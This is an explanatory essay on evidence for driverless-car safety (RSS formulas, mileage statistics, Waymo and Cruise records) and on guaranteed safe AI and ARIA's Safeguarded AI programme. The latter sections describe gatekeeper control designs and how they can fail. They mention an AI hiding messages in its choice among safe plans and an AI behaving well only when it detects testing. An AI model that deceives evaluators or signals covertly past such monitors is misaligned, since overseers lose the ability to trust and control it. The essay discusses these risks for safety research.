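Amazon could test its new authorization engine on quadrillions of past requests. Makers of driverless cars cannot use recorded traffic in the same way, because other drivers would have reacted differently to a different car. In 2017 Mobileye, Intel's driving technology division, proposed judging driverless cars by mathematical rules for safe driving. The same year, the research organization RAND argued for putting the cars on the road once they were slightly safer than human drivers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven its cars far enough to test some of the claims on each side.

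### A formula for the gap between two cars

No car can avoid every crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway has no escape if one of them swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, 2017) therefore requires only that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

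The rule about hitting cars from behind becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap, `d`:

```
d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)
```

Here `v_r` and `v_f` are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and `ρ` is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to `a` before it responds, and then brakes at `b_r` or harder. The front car brakes no harder than `b_f`. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

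Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² (`a`) during a response time of 0.5 seconds, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (`b_f`). The rear car covers 10.25 meters before braking and reaches 21 m/s, while the front car needs 25 meters to stop. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 meters to stop, so the gap must be at least 40.4 meters. If it brakes at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.8 meters is enough.

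The assumptions also determine how much traffic a road can carry. The last column below shows this capacity if every car is 5 meters long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 4,040 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. Before any collision, the gap must become unsafe. When it does, the rear car has to start its response, and the formula leaves it enough room to stop. Once it has stopped or regained a safe gap, the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. With several cars nearby, each one sets a limit on how fast the driverless car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all.

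Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wrote this proof for human readers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that they did not state the rules in formal logic, so nobody could derive the rules' consequences systematically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to show that a car following the rules along a lane will not collide. Its method also turns the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so researchers can test in simulation whether cars behave as modeled.

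### What the guarantee assumes

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 40.4-meter gap is five meters too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. They wanted regulators to choose the values, since cautious values block traffic and generous ones allow more crashes that the proof doesn't cover. This is reasonable, but a regulator who enforces the formula is also deciding how many crashes to accept.

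A driverless car can also do harm without being responsible for it under RSS. For example, it isn't responsible if it hits a pedestrian who crosses against a red light and steps out too close for it to stop. RSS also lets the car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped car, the driverless car may hit the stopped car without having broken a rule. Mobileye proved that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules, but some people break them.

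The largest omission from the proofs about driving decisions is perception. They assume that the car has correct data on where everything is and how fast it is moving. In the earlier example, if the sensors report the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 15, the software will accept a gap of 40 meters when the minimum is 51. If the sensors miss the front car, the software will not apply the formula.

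For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relied on statistics. They proposed at least two independent systems for detecting each object, and said that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a rate of one death per billion hours. By the 3/*r* rule, 100,000 hours without a dangerous error would support a rate of about 3 in 100,000 per hour for each system. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. But heavy rain can impair cameras and laser sensors together, just as separate teams of programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. The formal rules reduce how much a developer must establish by testing, but the developer must still test perception, which is probably the hardest part.

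### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

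Estimating that death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, includes the objection that the fleet could be larger. With 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars on public roads is already a large deployment, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

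Mobileye's researchers set a stricter target because they thought the public would accept driverless cars only if they were a thousand times safer than human drivers. Gathering evidence of that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and changing even one line of the planning software would mean starting again. They did not think simulation solved the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts how people react to one version of the software may be wrong about the next.

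### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, very close to the distance in RAND's calculation. That distance would be enough only if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. It has driven far enough to compare more frequent outcomes. The counts below are estimates based on the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for uncertainty in the human rate.

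| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are too large to be chance, so the main question is whether Waymo chose a fair benchmark. The benchmark uses police records for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For reported injuries, it also adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes not reported to police. Waymo's injury rate is similar across cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 crashes per million miles. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so differences in the benchmark account for most of the variation in results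 between cities.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents across several companies, 22% met or might have met this standard.

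Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes that caused nonfatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), an 81% reduction, which is close to Waymo's figure of 82%. The judgments were subjective, but the researchers counted every doubtful case against Waymo.

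In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is about 1.5 times the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, because it includes an allowance for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, it is more than five times their rate of 1.27 per million miles, probably in large part because Waymo's cars concentrate in dense neighborhoods while the outside study covered the whole urban area. Waymo's reported 90% reduction there depends heavily on adjusting the benchmark for where its cars drive. Even compared with the lower human rate, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about half as high.

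*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A crash involving an empty car can injure fewer people, but this cannot explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that deployed them also fell by 82%. The empty miles do weaken the comparison for someone who would otherwise drive. If each mile with a passenger requires another mile without one, an 82% reduction per mile becomes 64% per trip.

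The results also apply only to conditions like those in which Waymo has operated. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' warning that the cars use only mapped urban roads, and Waymo's data include little snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be less safe than a careful human driver. The figures also combine many software versions. Waymo approves new versions using a safety case with acceptance criteria and test results, rather than these figures.

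### What waiting would cost

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early deployment saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the scenarios. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

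Much of the estimated benefit of early deployment can come from assuming that cars improve faster once they are on the road. Suppose a country has 35,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars do a fifth of the driving. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would save 700 lives a year, and cars 90% safer would save 6,300. If early deployment produces the much safer cars in 10 years, while testing alone takes 15, deploying early saves 7,000 lives in the first decade and 31,500 in the next five years. Without the faster learning, the much safer cars arrive after 15 years either way, and deploying early saves only 10,500.

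Regulators would also have to know that a car was 10% safer, which is difficult. By the kind of calculation Kalra used in earlier work with Paddock, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence would take roughly 22 billion miles, about 80 times Waymo's total. Injury crashes are much more common, so showing the same reduction in them would take about 65 million miles at Waymo's benchmark rate. But a car that causes fewer injuries does not necessarily cause fewer deaths. Mobileye's researchers similarly objected to counting near misses, because the rare and difficult cases may follow a different pattern.

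Waymo's improvement was large enough to detect much sooner. Its benchmark implies that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same 271.3 million miles, 55 of them serious or fatal. A rule requiring proof of the whole car, including perception, would probably have kept Waymo from driving those miles, because nobody knows how to write a specification for everything a camera might see. Requiring proof only of the safe gap would have been a much smaller obstacle, but it would also have established less about the car's safety.

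This is the best evidence in the field for allowing a safer product without full proof, but it benefits from hindsight. A regulator that approved cars based on their makers' tests would have approved General Motors' Cruise as well as Waymo.

### Cruise and the risk of backlash

In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle hit her and threw her into the car's path. The dragging probably injured her further. California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped all driverless operation. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and one in 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs.

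If early failures turn the public against the technology, deploying early could delay the much safer cars that come later. In the example above, a delay of about 20 months would offset the 10,500 lives saved without faster learning, but with faster learning the delay would have to exceed six years. The case for waiting therefore depends on how long a backlash lasts and how many companies it affects.

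So far the damage has mostly been limited to the companies involved. In San Francisco, where the Cruise crash happened, Waymo's driverless miles grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. A Waymo car later struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. Waymo still completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. But two closures are a small sample, and a fatal crash clearly caused by a driverless taxi might do wider damage.

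Published records probably help. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive in a statement that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than overreact to "a single viral video." Outsiders could not do that for Cruise. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes in its driverless operation that people might have reported to police, but left the company out of their comparison of crash rates because it had not published suitable mileage data. The United States still does not require companies to report mileage, although such a rule would cost very little compared with any kind of proof.

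Formal rules probably would not have saved Cruise. The formula for a safe gap does not cover a person thrown into the car's path from another lane, or what the car should do after an impact. To stop dragging someone, the car first has to detect that the person is underneath it.

### Crashes that teach and catastrophes that don't

The argument for early deployment works for cars because a typical crash harms a few people and leaves a record. Engineers can correct the fault, and analysts can count crashes over the next million miles. Waymo's estimate for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, but each additional month of driving makes it more precise.

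If a faulty software update made thousands of cars ignore red lights on the same morning, many people could die before anyone stopped them. Years of data on separate, minor crashes would be little help in estimating the chance of such a fleet-wide failure, especially as the software keeps changing. A proof about a small component could be valuable here, even without a proof that the cars' perception works correctly. For example, a developer might prove that no car can install an update without a valid signature, or that an independent system can always stop the car.

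The same difference limits how far Waymo's record supports early deployment of more dangerous technologies. Suppose that releasing a system a year early saves 700 lives but carries some chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The release does more harm than good if that chance is greater than about one in 1,400. A year without a disaster is almost equally likely whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, so a regulator could not use a clean record to determine whether the release was worth the risk.

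## Guaranteed safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Engineers can learn from the crashes of driverless cars, but years without a disaster are little evidence that a system won't cause a catastrophe. Some AI researchers therefore want developers to give a mathematical guarantee of safety before they deploy their most powerful systems. In 2024, 17 of them described a general method they called "guaranteed safe AI". The same year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, set out to show that the method could work. Two years later, the agency had dropped much of the original plan and turned to verifying software.

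### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model of the AI's surroundings with a safety specification, which states which effects on those surroundings are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof about the drug pump needed no model of the patient because it concerned only a program's numerical inputs and outputs. Guaranteeing that the pump will not harm anyone would require a model of what the drug does to the body. That model would also have to deal with two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can sometimes give probabilities, such as how often a sensor fails, but sometimes they can give only a range, as Mobileye did for how hard the car in front might brake. The guarantee then has to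 hold for every value in the range.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer runs for longer. This is a loose use of "guarantee", because the estimate can still be wrong whenever the computation stops.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of ARIA's programme, gives an example of a specification in which the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below one in 10,000. An AI that would save 50 lives but has a one in 1,000 chance of harming somebody else would fail this test. Writing such a specification means settling a moral question as well as a technical one, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide what risks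 are acceptable.

They also rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
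| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 5: automated tests that also examine the system's internal states | 10: a sound limit on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behavior it has not yet covered. But a high level for one component cannot make up for a low level for another. Even a flawless proof gives little assurance if the specification is at level 2, where it is an English sentence that another AI interprets in a way nobody can inspect.

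### The case against relying on tests

Developers usually test an AI model on a set of questions and hire skilled people to provoke bad behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds real faults but doubt it can show that a powerful system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

Attackers make the problem worse because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose a model behaves safely on all but one of a million possible requests. Its average failure rate is one in a million, but for an attacker who finds that request it is 100%. Dalrymple therefore wants the limit on the probability of harm to hold for each starting condition in a defined set, which may be infinite, instead of on average across a sample.

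A capable AI might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. And the world changes after testing ends, partly because people react to the AI. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

Some of the supporting examples are weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles without a test driver intervening would show that a car probably fails less than once per million miles. By the earlier formula, a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing that test. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But engineers did this with approximate models and safety margins, not with a formal proof for each bridge.

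The researchers would require something close to proof. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to justify high confidence that a system is safe. The evidence could in principle be empirical, but the researchers expect tests alone to be insufficient for the most capable systems.

### Whether proof is the only safe path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks. They imagined barriers throughout the economy, such as chips that would not run uncertified AI programs, and drones and DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that "provable" meant the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, however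 clever the AI.

If a guarantee means mathematical certainty, then almost by definition only proof can provide one. This does not show that a drone or a DNA machine can be proved safe, or that other methods could not make AI safe enough. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, made a more modest claim. They wanted research on proof alongside less demanding methods such as testing, and accepted that there might be other ways to provide a guarantee.

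By late 2025 Tegmark was emphasizing a different design. In another talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed having the most powerful neural networks write ordinary programs, with proofs, and deploying those programs instead of the networks. Tegmark gave the example of a researcher who finds a better way to fly a rocket and writes the method down as code, so the researcher doesn't need to be on board to steer.

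### A gatekeeper at a dam

A gatekeeper lets the powerful system stay in use but checks what it does. Suppose an AI controls the water behind a dam, and the level must never exceed 100 meters. According to the world model, rivers add between 0 and 3 meters an hour. Each hour the AI proposes how much water to release through the turbines.

There is also a simple backup controller, which shuts off the turbines and opens a spillway. The spillway takes an hour to open and then lowers the level by 4 meters an hour, more than the rivers can add. In the worst case, the level rises 3 meters before the spillway opens and falls after that. The backup can therefore keep the dam safe if it takes over at 97 meters or below.

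So the gatekeeper only checks whether, in an hour, the water level will still be at or below 97 meters even if the rivers add the full 3 meters.

| Level now | AI proposes to release | Highest possible level in an hour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 0 m | 93 m | Allow |
| 95 m | 1.5 m | 96.5 m | Allow |
| 95 m | 0.5 m | 97.5 m | Refuse, and start the backup |
| 97 m | 3 m | 97 m | Allow |

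If the level starts at or below 97 meters, it is safe to start the backup. Every action the gatekeeper allows keeps the level at or below 97, so starting the backup will still be safe an hour later. By induction, the dam never overflows, whatever the AI proposes and even if no one understands how it works. The gatekeeper also starts the backup if the check does not finish in time. Engineers call this a simplex architecture, and Dalrymple describes it as one way to certify a system whose main controller is too complex to verify.

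Here the check takes one addition and one subtraction. For an electricity grid, the AI would have to find and submit a proof, which a much simpler program would check. Tegmark says a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

However, the trusted base is much larger than the checker, because it includes the water gauge, the spillway and the limit of 3 meters an hour. If a storm adds 5 meters an hour when the level is 97, the water will reach 102 meters before the spillway opens. A monitor that compares the rivers with the model could start the backup sooner, which helps if the reservoir is fairly empty when the storm begins. The specification also covers only the dam, so the backup could flood a village downstream without violating it.

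A safe plan can carry a hidden message, too. An AI that can choose among 1,024 acceptable plans can encode 10 bits of information in its choice, much as programs leaked secrets through the covert channels that the Orange Book warned about. Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 proposal, suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then communicate at most one bit, by answering or refusing. This would work for some mathematical problems, but most practical tasks have many acceptable answers unless someone adds a strict rule for choosing among them.

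### Modeling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Before the *Perseverance* rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its onboard software, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

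Living things are even harder to simulate. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and this was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complex. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's starting state, and when Google's scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

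Ammann answered these and other criticisms in 2025. She agreed that no model is exact, but said that a guarantee only needs a cautious model, one whose range of predictions always includes what really happens. The dam's model, for instance, does not predict the rainfall and only has to be right that the rivers never add more than 3 meters an hour. This is a good answer to Dickson's point about simulating every cell, but someone still has to establish the limit. Her own example of a useful simplification was a table tennis robot whose designers modeled the soft rubber on its bat as springs, and that model had no proven limit on its error.

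In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because a developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time listing what might go wrong and why. He likes formal verification and maintains a widely used tool for testing whether programs have specified properties. He works at Anthropic, but the talk gave his personal views.

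Supporters reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down in a world model at least lets others challenge them. This is an advantage, as seen in the arguments over Mobileye's braking figures, but the assumptions may still be false.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model well. The argument doesn't quite work, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a gatekeeper has to put limits on the results of every plan it allows.

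### Guarantees that last a short time

Ammann also replied that guarantees can be useful even if they cover only a short period. The dam's gatekeeper looks one hour ahead and then checks again. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why this might help. If the world model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*, a proof covering *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* at one in 10,000, this minimum is 99.9% for 10 steps, 90.5% for 1,000 steps and 36.8% for 10,000.

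But a system that renews a ten-step guarantee 1,000 times has still run for 10,000 steps, and unless something else changes, its overall chance of avoiding an error in the model is again 36.8%. Short guarantees are easier to prove and give engineers regular opportunities to correct the model or switch to the backup, but they do not by themselves make a bad model safer.

They also do not help with harm that takes a long time to appear. A gatekeeper that predicts effects an hour ahead could protect the dam, but it could not detect that a new drug causes cancer after ten years.

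### Which uses are left out

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that large neural networks are far too big to verify. A small language model has a few billion parameters, while each of the collision-avoidance networks has 13,000. Tools that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact would also reach irrelevant conclusions. Ammann largely agreed but said this did not affect her proposal, since a gatekeeper checks a network's outputs against the world model, which doesn't require explaining the network's parameters. She is right about gatekeepers, but Dalrymple's plan also included training smaller networks that a tool could verify directly.

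The objection that safety is difficult to specify formally is harder to answer. Nobody has formally defined harmful advice, and whether advice is harmful may depend on who reads it and what they do next. One reader of Ammann's replies asked how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Ammann generally responds to such problems by proposing to specify which states to avoid in one setting, such as a water level above 100 meters, instead of trying to capture human values.

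Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI will work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She thinks it suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behavior, such as electricity grids and supply chains. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the way most people now use AI. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite narrow, well-understood problems to argue that the method is feasible, and powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. The complaint is fair to the 2023 proposal but less fair to Ammann, who never presented the method as a complete solution and hopes that many narrow gatekeepers will together cover a lot of useful work.

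The approach's ability to compete depends on how much work its systems could do. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming handwritten or verified software at some tasks, and people to want to use it for those. He also considers a ban on AI agents unstable, because users can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answer. The reader who raised human psychology also wanted an estimate of how much valuable work the method could handle. Dalrymple had set a target, rather than an estimate, of more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI while the method was maturing.

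Dickson doubted that AI would help in time, because modeling seemed to need more expertise than any AI expected soon would have. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, but this does not provide a reliable model of the human body.

### DNA synthesis and the price of caution

DNA synthesis machines let laboratories make genetic material to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving the DNA a machine makes is safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson likewise assumed that a proof would require simulating whole bodies for years.

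Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. Engineers can probably specify that, but the proof would show only that the machine follows the list, not that the sequences on it are safe. Researchers often need new sequences, and they would have to wait for the board to approve them.

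Ammann proposed a cautious test instead of a list. To infect a human, a virus must enter a cell. A computer could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, modeling a patch of cell membrane only about 100 nanometers in radius. If none of the viral proteins could help the virus enter, the machine would make the sequence.

The same test would block some gene therapies, because they also carry genetic material into human cells. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 orders, including 5 for dangerous viruses and 300 for such therapies. A rule certain to stop all 5 may also stop the 300, in which case 98% of the orders it refuses would be therapies. A board could approve exceptions, but the safety of those orders would again depend on its judgment. If the board is slow, some laboratories will keep using older machines without the test.

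Ammann acknowledged this drawback and suggested a way to reduce it. Scientists would develop antibodies against each protein that helps viruses enter cells, and machines would block only the sequences for which no antibody worked. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies quickly, and monitoring stations would have to check the environment for the sequences. She accepted that this was not yet possible.

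The test is also less cautious than it looks, because it covers only viruses and a sequence can do harm in other ways, such as by producing a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted their screening system to stop toxic chemicals as well as pathogens. Each extra danger would need its own cautious test, which would probably block additional useful orders.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds proposed testing the supporters' confidence on a simpler physical object. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), an online post that shares its title with Tegmark's talks, he offered a bet about a mechanical lock:

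- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a lock, if the proof does not show that the lock cannot be mechanically picked, or if makers have built fewer than three consistent copies.
- If the lock exists, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
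- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody credible tries to pick them, each side gives half its stake to charity.

In 2025 Hatfield-Dodds still referred to the bet as open and said he would love to see a demonstration that might make him lose it. Its first deadline is December 31, 2026. If he wins then, it won't show that nobody could have built such a lock in time, because few engineers have a reason to try.

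The terms of the bet show how hard it is to write a specification. Another reader asked whether "picking" would include using a custom device that does something mechanical but surprising to the lock. The answer could decide the bet, and anyone writing a proof would have to settle it in advance.

### Careful developers and careless rivals

Some developers might agree to deploy powerful AI only with a guarantee, while others carry on as before. Dalrymple modeled this situation as a game between two players racing to build advanced AI. Each player chooses either restricted AI, which is used only with guarantees, or unrestricted AI. The payoffs range from 0 for an accident that ruins everything to 1 for winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident.

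| Your choice | Rival uses restricted AI | Rival uses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Unrestricted AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

These figures assume that unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing the accident and restricted AI a 0.6% chance. They also assume that restricted AI provides about 17% of the value of unrestricted AI for ten years, by which time it has made the world safe enough to lift the restrictions. A careful player is assumed to have only a 5% chance of beating a careless one, and a player who loses to an unrestricted rival to keep a tenth of the value.

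For example, if you restrict your AI and your rival does not, you win 5% of the time and get about 0.66, which adds 0.03 to your expected payoff. The rival wins the other 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, leaving you with 0.1, which adds almost 0.05. Your expected payoff is therefore 0.08.

In this model, if one player uses restricted AI, the chance of an accident falls only from 50% to about 47.5%, because the careless player nearly always wins the race. If both players use it, the chance falls to 0.6%. A proof requirement that binds only careful developers therefore mostly moves the lead to careless ones, the same displacement that a strict rule can cause among buyers.

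Each player does best by copying the other, so the result depends on trust. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a player is at least 57% sure that its rival will also show restraint. Proofs that anyone can check could help provide that confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them to inspections under nuclear treaties, which countries signed partly because they could verify each other's compliance. Omohundro suggested in comments on *Provably Safe AI* that provable hardware could also bind several parties to the same limits.

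Trust would not be enough if the players thought accidents less likely. Dalrymple chose a 50% chance of an accident to represent minimal confidence either way, not as an estimate. At 10%, with everything else the same, a player facing a restrained rival gets 0.89 from unrestricted AI and 0.66 from restricted AI. Both players would still be better off if both showed restraint, but each would gain by cheating. Below a risk of about 34%, an agreement would need penalties as well as proofs.

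A proof also applies only to the system it describes. Dickson asked how an inspector would know that the machine in the room matched the proof, or how a user could tell what was running at the other end of an internet connection. Ammann suggested tying each proof to its system with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could protect trade secrets. Even if all of this worked, the owner of an AI system with a valid proof could secretly run another system without one, so inspectors would have to look for undeclared computers, as nuclear inspectors look for undeclared sites.

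### ARIA's plan to build a consensus

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was also lead author of the 2024 proposal. He wanted to show that an AI with a gatekeeper could outperform existing methods in at least one valuable field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

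Dalrymple's larger aim was political. He hoped that a demonstration would help build a worldwide scientific consensus that people could limit the most advanced AI to uses with numerical guarantees and still benefit enough from it while the method matured. Countries and companies might then agree to that limit, which would move them from the worst outcome of the game toward the best. He recognized that safety alone would not persuade them, since a safe system is useful only if people will accept it in place of less safe ones.

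The work had three technical areas. Area 1 would create languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. Area 2 would adapt advanced AI to write models, find proofs and train verifiable controllers. ARIA planned to give one nonprofit £18 million for Area 2, with strict security because the results could also help people misuse AI. Area 3 would apply the work of the other two to real problems.

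In November 2025 ARIA canceled the machine-learning area, shortly before applications for the main award were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools in Area 1.

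ARIA later also canceled the second phase of applications to physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. This made sense if developers might keep the most dangerous systems from the public, but ARIA concluded that progress had disproved that hypothesis. Developers had released powerful AI before a gatekeeper was ready to compete with it, and no proof requirement had driven anyone away from gatekeepers.

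### The turn to tools and cybersecurity

Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May, Ammann published a new thesis with the same title as the old one, *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents, starting with cybersecurity. The technical areas also changed, so "Technical Area 2" now means something different.

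| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Area 1 | Languages and software for models and proofs | A broader set of tools, designed mainly for AI agents to use |
| Technical Area 2 | Machine learning | Applications, starting with cybersecurity |
| Technical Area 3 | Applications, such as electricity grids | None |

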